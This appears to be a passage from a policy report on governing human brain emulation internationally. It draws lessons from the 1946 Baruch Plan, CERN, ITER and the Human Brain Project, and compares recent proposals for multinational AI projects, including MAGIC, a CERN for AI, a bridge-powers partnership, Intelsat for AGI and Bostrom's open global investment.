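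Some imbalance was unavoidable because one side had bombs and the other had none. Negotiators could have reduced it by pairing the steps, for instance by closing an American plant whenever the Soviet Union opened a mining region to surveyors. The consultants left the timetable to later talks because they thought it would affect whether states accepted the plan but not whether the plan worked. That was a serious misjudgement, because the timetable determined which side would be exposed if the plan failed.

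### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the authority, its monopoly and the stages, but added penalties for violations. Under his proposal, set out in a speech on 14 June 1946 and printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the treaty would fix penalties for holding a bomb or bomb material, seizing one of the authority's plants, obstructing its work, or running a dangerous project without a licence. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such a penalty under the UN Charter, so Baruch insisted that the veto should not be used to protect violators.

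He argued that there would be no time to debate. Once the authority had built plants in several countries, a state that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He also said that the public overestimated denaturing. Zaidi and Dafoe think he weakened the authority by shifting mining and refining to private industry. The speech is less definite. It puts uranium under the authority's "dominion" but lets the form of control over each type of deposit depend on local conditions.

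Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the UN's voting rules. They were probably right, because the only penalty likely to stop a great power was war, and abolishing the veto would not have made war with the Soviet Union any less destructive. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which made it hard for him to give way.

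Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft treaty that banned the production and use of atomic weapons and required states to destroy their stocks within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to destroy its arsenal before any system of control existed, while the Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that evening that Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico had spoken in support of the American approach.

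The Soviet position shifted a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, draws on cables from Stalin's files. In October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn warned his superiors that they seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies that would operate within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

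On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a second cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations, Gromyko objected that a ban on the weapons should come first and that the proposals on the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter. The vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. The commission kept meeting and admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) recounts that the talks stopped altogether that November.

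### Competing explanations

Many historians blame Stalin for the failure. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he didn't want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Holloway adds that the care Stalin took over the negotiations doesn't show that he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

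Others stress that Washington didn't want an agreement much either. The US army was shrinking fast, and many officials thought only the bomb could deter a Soviet attack on Europe. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought Soviet industry was too backward to catch up soon, so he had little fear of an arms race. The historian Shane Maddock goes further, calling Baruch's plan an obvious propaganda ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the consultants, at least, sincerely believed their scheme could work, but that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had.

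Another explanation is the way the talks were conducted. Wu, who studied them for the US Congress, writes that two of their distinctive features were excessive American reliance on a technical plan and a lack of attention to Soviet requirements. Truman had picked Baruch largely for his standing with conservatives, and soon regretted it.

Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would not have been enough, because any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to bomb the Soviet programme. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have since argued that this conflict between transparency and security explains why arms control is rare. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail. Only very different circumstances might have saved it, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of equal strength.

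These explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for emulation. Other leaders might succeed if Stalin was the obstacle, but if the obstacle was what inspectors would see, the same problem could arise with any technology whose facilities are worth attacking or robbing. An emulation authority would probably face a milder version of that problem. Large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors would reveal few new targets, but they could learn how a state guards its templates.

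The balance of power is also more favourable than in 1946. Nobody has a human template, and the best brain maps are public, so no state would have to give up a monopoly. Yet governments took the 1946 plan seriously because atomic bombs had just destroyed two cities at the end of a world war, and emulation has done no harm that would move them in the same way. Governments could agree on fair terms before the first human template exists, but they have little reason to hurry. Once it exists, they would have a reason, but the state that owned it would want a timetable like the American one. This strengthens the case for signing a staged charter early.

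### Is there a uranium of brain emulation?

The consultants wrote only about atomic energy, so any conclusion about emulation is an inference from their reasoning. Uranium suited their plan because nobody could make a bomb without it, rich ores were rare, it had few other uses, and nobody could copy it. The table applies these four tests to what an emulation project needs.

| Input | Can a project do without it? | Is it rare? | Does it have few other uses? | Would a count of it stay meaningful? |
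|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium in 1946 | No | Yes, in rich ores | Yes | Yes |
| Electron microscopes | Probably, with expansion microscopy | Fairly | No | Less so as imaging gets faster |
| Advanced chips | No | Few countries can make them | No | Less so as chips improve |
| Preserved human brains | Not for a scan, but copying a template needs none | No | Fairly | Yes, until the first template leaks |
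| Templates | Only by making a new one | Yes, at first | Yes | No, anyone who has one can copy it |

How easily a state could hide a brain-imaging project would depend partly on how fast its microscopes were. At the pace of the Wellcome plan for a mouse, one electron microscope would take about 120,000 years to image a human brain, so finishing in ten years would require 12,000 of them. Such a project would be about as hard to hide as the huge wartime uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. But if light microscopes and expanded tissue made imaging a hundred times faster per microscope, the state would need only 120, and they would resemble those in ordinary biology departments.

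Chips come closer to uranium in one respect, since few countries can make the best ones, but they have many more other uses. A data centre with a million processors could run one emulation on 2% of them while the rest ran language models. To find it, inspectors would have to establish what the chips were being used for, and the consultants wanted to avoid such questions about purpose. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that governments can control the nuclear supply chain with relatively little disruption to industry, but the same is not true of computing. The number of processors needed for an emulation would also keep falling, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. If an emulation needs 20,000 of today's processors and performance doubles every two years, it would need only about 20 processors after two decades.

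Brains are much more like clay in that they are plentiful. Tens of millions of people die every year, and the chemicals that preserve tissue are standard laboratory supplies. A brain must be preserved quickly and well, which rules out most of those brains but leaves far more than any project would need. An authority's one advantage would be that many countries already regulate what laboratories may do with human tissue, so it could build on existing permits and records.

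Specialists may be the scarcest input today, but a state could train more within a few years, and AI may soon do much of their work. Tracking where specialists go would also be the kind of intrusion that the consultants expected everyone to resent.

No single input passes, but imaging a large part of a human brain in enough detail to see its synapses comes fairly close. Anyone making a new human emulation from scans would have to do this for at least one brain, or for parts of many. If the authority alone were allowed to do it, a national project would be illegal whatever its stated purpose, just as a national uranium mine would have been. Doctors would also want such maps, for example to study dementia, so the authority would have to make maps for them, as the 1946 body would have supplied uranium to its few commercial users.

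This would protect only the making of templates. A thief who stole a finished one would never need to scan a brain.

### Where a line could run

Under the consultants' method, work would count as dangerous if it solved any of the main problems in making a human emulation: scanning the brain, turning the scan into a working model, or running the model. Nations would keep control of research on flies, fish, mice and small samples of human tissue. Limiting the human samples to one cubic centimetre would allow a thousand times the volume of the largest human reconstruction so far, but less than a thousandth of a brain.

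A state could evade such a limit by dividing one brain among 1,200 laboratories. The consultants considered a similar evasion using small reactors and decided that even a dozen or more in one country would produce too little material to matter. Scans are easier to combine, so the limit would have to apply to each donor as well as each laboratory. Even that might fail if the first human emulations are composites, because 1,200 donors could each contribute a different cubic centimetre. The authority would also need to cap the total volume each member state images, which would be much harder to audit.

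A brain wiring diagram without data on how the cells behave is roughly comparable to denatured fuel. If researchers learn to infer the behaviour of cells from their structure, every human diagram already published could become the basis for an emulation, even if it seemed safe to publish at the time. The authority would have to do this research itself to know how close this was to happening.

The authority proposed in 1946 could have stopped leasing fuel to a type of reactor that turned out to be dangerous, but an emulation authority could not recall a file that thousands of people had downloaded. The consultants wanted to leave as much work as possible in national hands and tighten the rules later if they had to. With human scans, it is safer to treat them as dangerous from the start and release them as they prove harmless, even though this would delay some medical research. Leasing would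 also have to change. Members could hire emulations that ran on the authority's own computers, but they could never take a template home, because the authority could not trust them to return it without keeping a copy.

Mouse research is the hardest case. The methods for turning a mouse scan into a working model would probably be most of what anyone needs to do the same with a human scan, and few governments would agree to keep them secret. The consultants also expected all atomic knowledge to become public eventually, but they could accept this because a state would still need uranium to build a bomb. A state that knew how to emulate a mouse would probably already have the human brain, microscopes and computers it needed to emulate a person.

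## How do CERN, ITER and the Human Brain Project share control?

The Atomic Development Authority never opened a laboratory, so it offers no evidence about how states run one together. CERN's members have run one since the 1950s, and ITER's seven members are building a fusion reactor in southern France. The Human Brain Project, which the European Union largely funded from 2013 to 2023, set out to simulate a human brain, so its aim was the closest of the three to emulation. None of them has had to guard anything like a template, so every comparison with an emulation authority is an inference.

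| | CERN | ITER | Human Brain Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the equipment? | CERN owns the accelerators; universities and national agencies supply most of the detectors | ITER, until France takes over the reactor to dismantle it | The participating institutes |
| Who pays? | Member states, by national income | Europe about 45% of construction, six others about 9% each | The EU about two-thirds, partners the rest |
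| Who decides? | A council with one vote per state | A council, unanimously on the largest questions | Boards of participating scientists, under a contract with the European Commission |
| Who hires? | The council, on the director-general's advice | The director-general; members also lend staff | Each institute |
| Who may use the results? | Anyone | Anyone may read the science; members share rights to inventions | Mostly anyone |

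### CERN gives every member one vote

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) confines the organisation to pure, fundamental research and rules out military work. It requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them available, but no member has to pass on information if it thinks this would harm its own security. Members therefore share what they discover at CERN but can keep work at their national laboratories secret.

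Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, whatever it pays. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting. The budget needs two-thirds of those voting, a new programme or director-general needs two-thirds of all members, and a new member needs every member's consent. Contributions are based on national income averaged over three years. In CERN's scale for 2026, Germany pays 20.4% of a total of CHF 1.23 billion and Estonia pays 0.17%, so Germany pays about 120 times as much for the same vote. Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* puts the membership at 25, so any nine states can block a decision that needs two-thirds of all members, even the nine that pay least, which together contribute under 6% of the budget.

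The large contributors have some protection. Before the council votes on certain matters, a finance committee makes a recommendation, which can depend on how much the states in favour contribute as well as how many there are. For CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), for instance, the committee needed a majority of states that also paid at least 51% of all contributions. Germany, Britain and France together pay 48.5%, so they would need one more country to block such a recommendation. The convention also lets members choose which programmes to join and pay for, provided they join at least one basic programme. A state that loses the vote on a new machine may therefore be able to stay out of it.

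Members also watch how much of their money comes back as orders for their companies. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* rates the supply contracts of only seven of the 25 members as well balanced for the year from March 2026. The seven include both host states, France and Switzerland, but not Germany or Britain. CERN can reserve some tenders for companies from countries with low returns, which probably makes equipment more expensive but helps governments defend their contributions at home.

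CERN owns its accelerators, but most of the money for the detectors, which record the collisions, comes from the funding agencies of the universities and laboratories that build them. A country can therefore pay its full dues to CERN and still hold up an experiment. *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI's Cern funding withdrawal* (Times Higher Education, November 2026) reported that the Nobel laureates David Politzer and Giorgio Parisi had joined a protest against Britain's decision to stop supporting an upgrade to LHCb, one of the main detectors.

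The CERN convention has sensible rules for dividing up physical property, but they would not work well for a template. A state that joins late makes a special payment towards the equipment that others have already bought, and CERN uses the money to reduce the other members' contributions. If the members dissolve the organisation, they share any surplus in proportion to what each has paid. A working brain can't usefully be divided in this way, so every member would want a complete copy, even one that had paid only 2% of the cost.

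### Who will pay for CERN's next collider?

CERN shut down its main machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 2026 for an upgrade, and plans to run it again from 2030 to 2041. CERN's preferred successor to it is the Future Circular Collider, a 91-kilometre ring under the French–Swiss border. *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (Canelli, 2026) reports that the council unanimously adopted a strategy in favour of the new collider on 22 May 2026.

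But the vote did not commit anyone to pay. CERN Council's *Council Resolution on the 2026 Update of the European Strategy* (2026) describes the strategy as a scientific vision, not a funding decision. The council asked CERN's managers to seek pledges of money or equipment from members, non-members and the EU, so that the council can decide by 2028. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) adds that the council will take account of public consultations in France and Switzerland. CERN has to satisfy the public in both countries because both are host states.

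The collider would cost CHF 15 billion over about 12 years. In *Think Big*, CERN expects most of that to come from its annual budget. At the 2026 rate, members would pay CHF 14.8 billion over 12 years, so more than half of their contributions would have to go to the collider. Private donors, including a fund set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, have pledged about €860 million. CERN says this is the first time private donors have agreed to support one of its flagship projects.

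Germany is the main doubter of the proposed collider. In 2024 its research ministry said it could not afford the €4–5 billion it expected to owe, as Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe’s nuclear research organisation* reported. In October, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) still listed German reluctance among the project's difficulties. Germany has one vote in 25, but the collider would be much harder to build without German money. CERN's equal votes work because members rarely try to impose a large new expense on a country that pays a fifth of the bill.

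Members had similar doubts about the Large Hadron Collider. Canelli recalls that some were reluctant to commit, that CERN reduced its permanent staff by about 800 during construction to absorb the cost, and that the United States eventually contributed around half a billion dollars. CERN's council approved the collider 14 months after the US Congress cancelled a larger machine, the Superconducting Super Collider, which was already under construction. Canelli attributes the different outcomes to Europe's willingness to see the project through. The treaty probably helped too, because it obliges members to contribute every year and no single parliament could cancel the collider. This compares only two projects, but it suggests that joint ownership can make a long project more stable.

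### ITER's members pay in parts

ITER is a more useful precedent in one respect, because its members include rivals. Euratom (the EU's atomic energy body), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed its treaty in November 2006. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported in September that Russia still has a role in ITER despite EU sanctions.

Euratom, the host, pays five elevenths of ITER's construction cost, and each of the other members pays one eleventh. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, also requires the host to provide the land, roads, power supply and cooling water, and to set up an international school for the children of staff.

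ITER's members contribute mostly parts. Each member has a domestic agency that orders components from its own companies and ships them to France. Governments preferred this to paying cash because their industries would learn how to build a fusion reactor. The arrangement also required several members to make the same parts. Europe and South Korea both build sections of the steel vessel that will hold the hot gas, and six members made superconducting cable for the magnets.

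The ITER treaty gives every member a veto over the largest questions, including the choice of director-general, the total budget, the division of costs, new members and amendments. On smaller matters, such as the annual budget and senior appointments, members vote only if they can't reach consensus. Their votes are weighted by contribution, and they had to agree on the weights unanimously. Decisions about safety and licensing also need the host's consent, since ITER must obey French nuclear law.

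ITER's rules on inventions are generous to its members. ITER owns whatever its own staff invent, including staff on loan from governments. A company that invents something while making a part can keep the patent if its country's law allows. But the other members receive a free, permanent licence to use the invention in publicly funded fusion research, and can obtain a licence for commercial fusion on terms no worse than anyone else's. A member that pays 9% of the construction cost therefore gets the same research rights as the one that pays 45%. The council must agree unanimously on the rules for licensing to outsiders. Members keep what they knew before they joined, although they must license much of what goes into the machine, with weaker duties for trade secrets. They may use what they receive through ITER only for peaceful purposes, and their national export controls still apply.

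Delays have also made the treaty's end date a problem. The treaty came into force in October 2007 for 35 years, with the last five reserved for shutting the reactor down. Experiments must therefore stop in 2037 unless France agrees to a shorter shutdown or the members extend the treaty. Under ITER's current schedule, research starts in 2034, but fusion with deuterium and tritium, the fuel a power station would use, starts only in 2039. The members can extend the treaty by up to ten years, but they must decide unanimously by 2036, so any one of them could block the extension and the reactor might close before it had done what they built it for. An emulation treaty with a fixed term would run the same risk, since estimates of when emulation will work differ by decades.

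### How much of ITER's delay comes from its governance?

In 2006 ITER's members expected construction to take ten years and cost €5 billion, with the reactor starting in 2016, according to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*. In 2024 the director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, presented the current schedule and estimated that the latest changes alone would add about €5 billion. The start has slipped 18 years, to 2034, but this somewhat exaggerates the delay because the original plan was to begin with a short test of an incomplete machine, and the machine should now be ready for research when it starts.

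Nobody knows ITER's total cost, because members that deliver parts don't have to disclose what they paid for them. In 2018 ITER estimated the total at about $22 billion. The US Department of Energy extrapolated from the cost of the American parts and arrived at $65 billion, which ITER disputed. An authority whose members contributed scans or software instead of money would also have difficulty determining its total cost, and each member would have a reason to overstate the value of its contribution.

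The ITER treaty requires the council to appoint an independent assessor of the organisation's management every two years. The 2013 assessors, led by former laboratory director William Madia, found that the central organisation was responsible for the reactor but had little authority over the domestic agencies, which controlled most of the money. They recommended aligning the agencies' interests with the project's, cutting the number of senior managers and replacing the director-general early. Bernard Bigot took over in 2015 after insisting on a reserve fund for design changes and the power to make technical decisions that bound the agencies.

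Later delays came from problems that a single contractor could also have run into. By 2022 engineers had found that some sections of the vessel did not fit together closely enough to weld and that pipes cooling the heat shields had cracked. France's nuclear regulator had also held up assembly until ITER answered its questions about safety, and the pandemic had closed factories. The Superconducting Super Collider was a national project, yet its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion before Congress cancelled it.

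Governance probably explains a large part of ITER's first decade of delay and much less of the second. A more precise split would be a guess, because the effects of governance are hard to separate from those of design changes, which cost more when seven agencies have already signed contracts for the old design.

### The Human Brain Project and its critics

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, persuaded the European Commission that the whole human brain could be simulated within about a decade. The model would have combined data from many brains rather than copying one person's. When the Commission chose the Human Brain Project in January 2013, the planned budget was about €1 billion over ten years. The final budget was €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million. That total is roughly six times what Schons thinks a serious attempt at a fly-sized brain would cost.

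The project was in trouble within a year. Its leaders dropped a group of cognitive neuroscience laboratories from the plan for the next phase, and in July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists published an open letter to the Commission. They argued that the project was too narrow and badly run, threatened to boycott it and demanded an independent review. Several hundred others later signed the letter. Many of the critics also thought that nobody knew enough about the brain to simulate one, and they have turned out to be right.

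The project brought in a mediator, Wolfgang Marquardt, who headed the Jülich research centre in Germany. His committee reported in March 2015 and largely sided with the critics. It found that the same scientists decided how to spend the money, received much of it and sat on the bodies that were supposed to supervise them. The committee also thought EPFL had too much power as coordinator, and recommended that an independent legal body take over. The project replaced its three-member executive committee with broader boards, brought cognitive neuroscience back and put more effort into tools that other researchers could use.

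By September 2023 the Human Brain Project had produced a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the human brain, personalised models for planning epilepsy surgery, which doctors were testing in a clinical trial, and large computers whose circuits imitate neurons. It had not produced a simulation of a whole human brain. Better governance would hardly have changed that, since researchers still can't measure most of the properties such a simulation needs. But independent supervisors might have exposed the problem earlier, because they would have had less reason to defend the original promise.

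The tools survive in EBRAINS, an online research infrastructure run by a non-profit association in Brussels. The EU gave it €38 million for 2024 to 2026, less than a third as much per year as it had spent on the Human Brain Project. According to Grasenick and Kämpfer (2024), *Plans and Processes for the Governance of the Project*, an assembly of the partners has the final say in how EBRAINS runs this grant, and the leaders of the eight work packages form the board that manages the project.

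By the final review in November 2023, the complaint about governance had changed. The reviewers asked EBRAINS to "streamline the governance structure" and reuse the association's existing bodies. As a result, several work package leaders also sit on the association's management board, and the association's advisers also advise the project. This is efficient, but it partly restores the overlap of roles that the mediators had criticised. EBRAINS does have a formal process for conflicts of interest. An emulation authority would face a more severe version of this trade-off, because so few people work on brain emulation that it would be hard to find competent supervisors with no stake in the work.

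### A network that owns nothing

The International Brain Initiative avoids almost all of these disputes by doing much less. Representatives of brain research programmes in Japan, South Korea, Europe, the United States and Australia announced it in Canberra in December 2017, about 20 months after the first large meeting on their shared challenges. China and Canada joined later. Its members agree on standards for sharing data, discuss the ethics of neuroscience and try not to duplicate each other's work, but they have no joint laboratory or treaty. The Kavli Foundation, an American charity, led the initiative until January 2022, when a small secretariat at the University of British Columbia took over, funded by Canadian and Japanese research bodies.

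Both the United States and China could join because membership costs them almost nothing and gives nobody control over their research. But a member could build a human template at home without breaking any agreement. A network like this could still probably handle the interim duties that the first emulation treaty might contain, such as sharing scans and giving notice of an attempt to emulate a mammal. The practical obstacle would be funding, because a secretariat that depends on short-term grants is poorly suited to keeping a register that states must trust for decades.

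### What would a human emulation change?

CERN's members can share everything they produce because none of it gives one state power over another. A government that had learned the mass of the Higgs boson a year before its rivals would have gained little except prestige. The most valuable invention from CERN is probably the World Wide Web, invented in 1989. CERN put the software in the public domain in 1993. Nobody had foreseen what the Web would be worth, and its value to each country grew as others adopted it.

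ITER is a harder case because a country that mastered fusion could earn a great deal from it. But any member that wanted to use ITER's inventions would first have to spend ten years or more building a power station, and the other members would see it being built and hold the same licences. Even a valuable product can be safe to share if no member can turn it into a decisive lead before the rest catch up.

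These projects may also have held together for other reasons. No European country in the 1950s could easily have matched American accelerators alone, and most of CERN's founders were allies. ITER's members also had a long time to get used to each other. The failure of the 1946 plan fits the view that countries are less willing to share control of a technology that would give one of them a decisive advantage, but it had several other causes. A handful of cases can't settle the question, though it is hard to think of a joint project whose members pooled a technology that any of them could have used immediately to dominate the others.

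Brain mapping is still more like particle physics than bomb-making, so an authority could probably work as CERN does up to and including the first mouse emulation. A human template would be different if computers were cheap by then, because the first member to get it might gain the kind of lead over the others that ITER's members have no reason to fear.

Equal licences would make this worse. The rule that makes ITER fair would let every member use the template at home, so seven members would keep seven copies. If each copy had a 2% chance per year of being stolen, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft over ten years would be 76% with seven copies, compared with 18% with one. The 2% is only an assumption, but whatever the true figure, the template could leak from more places.

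The size of their equipment also protects CERN and ITER. A member that falls out with either one can take home its scientists and what they have learned, but not something as large as CERN's 27-kilometre accelerator. An emulation project would lack this protection, because a simple template would fit in a few suitcases.

In-kind contributions might still work well for the scan. Seven members could each image a seventh of a brain, and none would have a whole brain's data until they combined their shares. Their laboratories would gain contracts and experience, as their companies do from ITER. But neurons run across every cut, so the pieces would have to match at the edges far more precisely than the sections of ITER's vessel. Once the members had assembled the scan and built a template from it, having divided the imaging would no longer protect anyone.

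The authority also could not publish everything. At CERN, any member can check the results for itself, which removes one common reason for suspicion. If only a few people were allowed to examine a template, the other members would have to rely on those people to report what it could do and how many copies were running.

CERN and ITER can also do as they like with their property. A council that switches off an accelerator harms only its users, but a human emulation may be a person. When ITER's experiments end, France will receive the reactor and a fund to pay for dismantling it. If an emulation authority copied that rule, the end of the treaty would leave one state to decide whether to keep the emulations running.

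## What do current proposals for multinational AI projects contain?

Several writers have called for a "CERN for AI", but they mean very different things by it. Chatham House, a London think tank, considers CERN as a model for governing AI, in the hope that countries could cooperate without much politics. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage wants to merge the leading AI efforts into one secure and transparent project. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has called for a CERN for AI, but RAISE, the EU's plan for AI in science, is much more modest. Science|Business reported that it will connect existing scientists rather than create a new institute. Four of its planned funding rounds total €120 million.

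Few of these plans would copy CERN's constitution. According to Science|Business, Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, has listed what it thinks made CERN succeed, including an intergovernmental treaty, purely public funding, and independence from companies and individual governments. But the most detailed European plan, *Building CERN for AI* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, deliberately omits the treaty and the purely public funding. CFG believes a treaty would take too long, and it wants companies to contribute money and expertise.

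### Four designs for a joint project

Besides CFG's plan, which dates from early 2025, three others are detailed enough to compare. The oldest, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It proposed a single laboratory with the sole right to develop advanced AI and a worldwide moratorium for everyone else. It is the closest AI equivalent of the Atomic Development Authority.

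*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues including the prominent AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with plenty of AI talent and money but too little of either to keep up with the United States and China alone. The fourth design is Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", a proposed project to build AGI. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat, a satellite organisation that sold a service, is a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project because people will probably use AGI mostly for business, not for war or science.

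| | MAGIC | CFG's CERN for AI | Bridge-powers partnership | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Develop advanced AI safely, with no competitors | Make general-purpose AI trustworthy and strengthen Europe's economy | End dependence on American and Chinese models | Build AGI under a monopoly that no single country controls |
| Members | Any state that accepts the moratorium | EU and associated states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Not listed | The US and eight allies; others may buy in |
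| Ownership | Member states collectively | Public control; companies advise and may share some patents | Left to the founders | Shareholders, with the US holding 52% |
| Site | One neutral country | A central hub, with other work spread across Europe | A few core facilities | Half the computing in the US, half in other founding states |
| Secrecy | Nearly total | Open by default, with a secure tier | Members share research; release of models undecided | Very strict; models encrypted |
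| Outsiders | No advanced AI, and no advanced chips | Partial membership, and free use of the safer models | Some could join as research partners | Equity and access if they stop training frontier models; otherwise no AI trade |

MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI both depend on a monopoly, but they would use it in opposite ways. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted MAGIC to slow development. Its laboratory would first try to match existing models with designs whose limits it could prove, and would stop if it failed. They admitted there was little evidence that such designs would work. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. That would bring AGI sooner, but it would also put the project far enough ahead of any rival to pause at dangerous moments. The gamble makes sense only if the project's leaders do pause, and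 shareholders who had just paid for the largest training run in history would press them not to. Forethought describes the plan as a work in progress that it doesn't intend to develop further.

CFG wants Europe to build AI that hospitals and manufacturers can rely on, and does not propose a monopoly. It would reserve at least a quarter of the budget for basic research because the pursuit of quick commercial results would otherwise crowd it out. It estimates that the first three years would cost €30–35 billion, including about €25 billion for data centres.

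### The case for middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without their own frontier models (the most capable ones) must either buy American or Chinese AI or let their economies and armed forces fall behind. If they buy, the seller can take their data, hold back its best models or cut them off.

The danger of a cut-off is real. Dutch state secretary Aerdts confirmed in August that an American export-control decision had abruptly cut European users off from two Anthropic models in June (*Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, 2026). Europe had no say in that decision and no right to appeal it. Aerdts added that all users had lost access, so the decision did not single out Europeans, but a hospital that relied on the models would have been affected just the same.

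It is less clear that the bridge powers could catch up. When Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. They projected that the most expensive training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and that this cost would rise 2.4-fold a year, reaching about $38 billion in 2030. Forethought expects $1 trillion by then. A partnership could afford $38 billion but probably not $1 trillion. The lower estimate already looked doubtful, since it implied $1.1 billion for 2026, while a footnote to it cites the chief executive of Anthropic, who expected runs of $5–10 billion by that year.

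Their argument about talent is also weaker than it sounds. They write that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But the count includes anyone born elsewhere who has moved to California, and birthplace is weak evidence of who would return for a public-sector project. The partnership would also depend on American chips for years.

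Abecassis and colleagues reply that an unsuccessful partnership would still leave its members with trained people, good datasets and data centres they could use for other things. This is a fair point, and a joint project with useful by-products is easier to defend than one that is worthwhile only if it wins a race.

### What members and outsiders would get

The designs differ most in how they treat the United States. Abecassis and colleagues exclude it by definition, since it can reach the frontier alone. Forethought builds its project around the United States. The other eight founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with it, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Together these eight would own 15% of the equity, or less than 2% each on average. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding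 group to make it easier for China to join later.

A country could hardly belong to both projects, because Forethought's members would promise not to train frontier models outside the joint one. But Forethought also suggests that allies could threaten to start their own programme, an "Airbus for AGI", to get better terms from the United States. A bridge-powers partnership might therefore be most useful as a bargaining chip, even if it never produced a leading model.

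Countries that stayed out of Intelsat for AGI would still have a strong reason to cooperate. Forethought's proposal reserves 10% of the equity for states "in good standing", meaning those that don't train large models without permission or attack members. Half of that would be divided equally among countries and half according to population. These states could also buy access to the AI and trade in what it produced. A state that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

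MAGIC would offer non-members almost nothing except the chance to join, and members would refuse to sell them advanced chips. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted every state that signed to receive the benefits, such as new medicines. But they saw that a laboratory open to scientists from everywhere would be hard to keep secure. Many states would therefore observe the moratorium and receive the results, while only a small, carefully vetted group of researchers worked inside. The laboratory would check findings before sharing them, even with members' own scientists. Most members would be paying for work they could not inspect, which would be hard for governments that distrust each other to accept.

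CFG proposes a less drastic solution, with full and partial membership. Full members would pay more, vote and have access to the secure tier, while partial members would see only the less sensitive research. Any member that passed on technology without permission could lose its vote or its membership. Politicians from the member states would sit on the governing board, advised by independent experts. This would avoid the Human Brain Project's conflicts of interest, though members might use their seats to steer money towards their own industries. CFG would limit this risk by keeping politicians out of daily decisions.

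CFG also hopes its proposed laboratory can open much faster than CERN did by using a joint undertaking, a type of public-private body that EU law already provides for. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs Europe's public supercomputers, began work ten months after it was proposed. But the EU's auditors found that it still had only 36 staff in 2023, which EuroHPC blamed on a shortage of specialists and administrators. CFG's laboratory could likewise be founded quickly and still lack the staff it needs to operate.

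### Bostrom's alternative: sell shares

Nick Bostrom doubts that states need a consortium. In his alternative, which he calls open global investment, one or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and anyone in the world could buy shares. Foreign governments, including rivals of the host country, could invest through their sovereign wealth funds, perhaps up to 20% each. The companies might reserve shares with extra votes for citizens of countries that accept common safety rules. The host government would still regulate the companies but would promise not to nationalise them.

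Bostrom's case against a state consortium is largely practical. Existing AI companies and their investors would resist merging into one. Governments would have to find enormous sums and entrust them to a new kind of organisation, whereas company law has worked for centuries. Scientists from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, would have opportunities to steal the models, a risk CERN did not face. He also thinks private shareholders offer some protection against the host government, which might hesitate to seize a company in which its own richest and best-connected citizens had invested.

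He responds to the complaint that share ownership is unequal by comparing it with nationalisation. If the United States nationalised AGI, 95.8% of the world's people would own none of it. Shares are also very unequally distributed, but slightly less so, with a Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality) of roughly 0.90 to 0.92, against 0.96 for an American national project. He concedes that an international project might be fairer still and more acceptable to the great powers, and that neither approach would stop rivals by itself. The Soviet Union, for example, responded to Intelsat by setting up its own satellite network.

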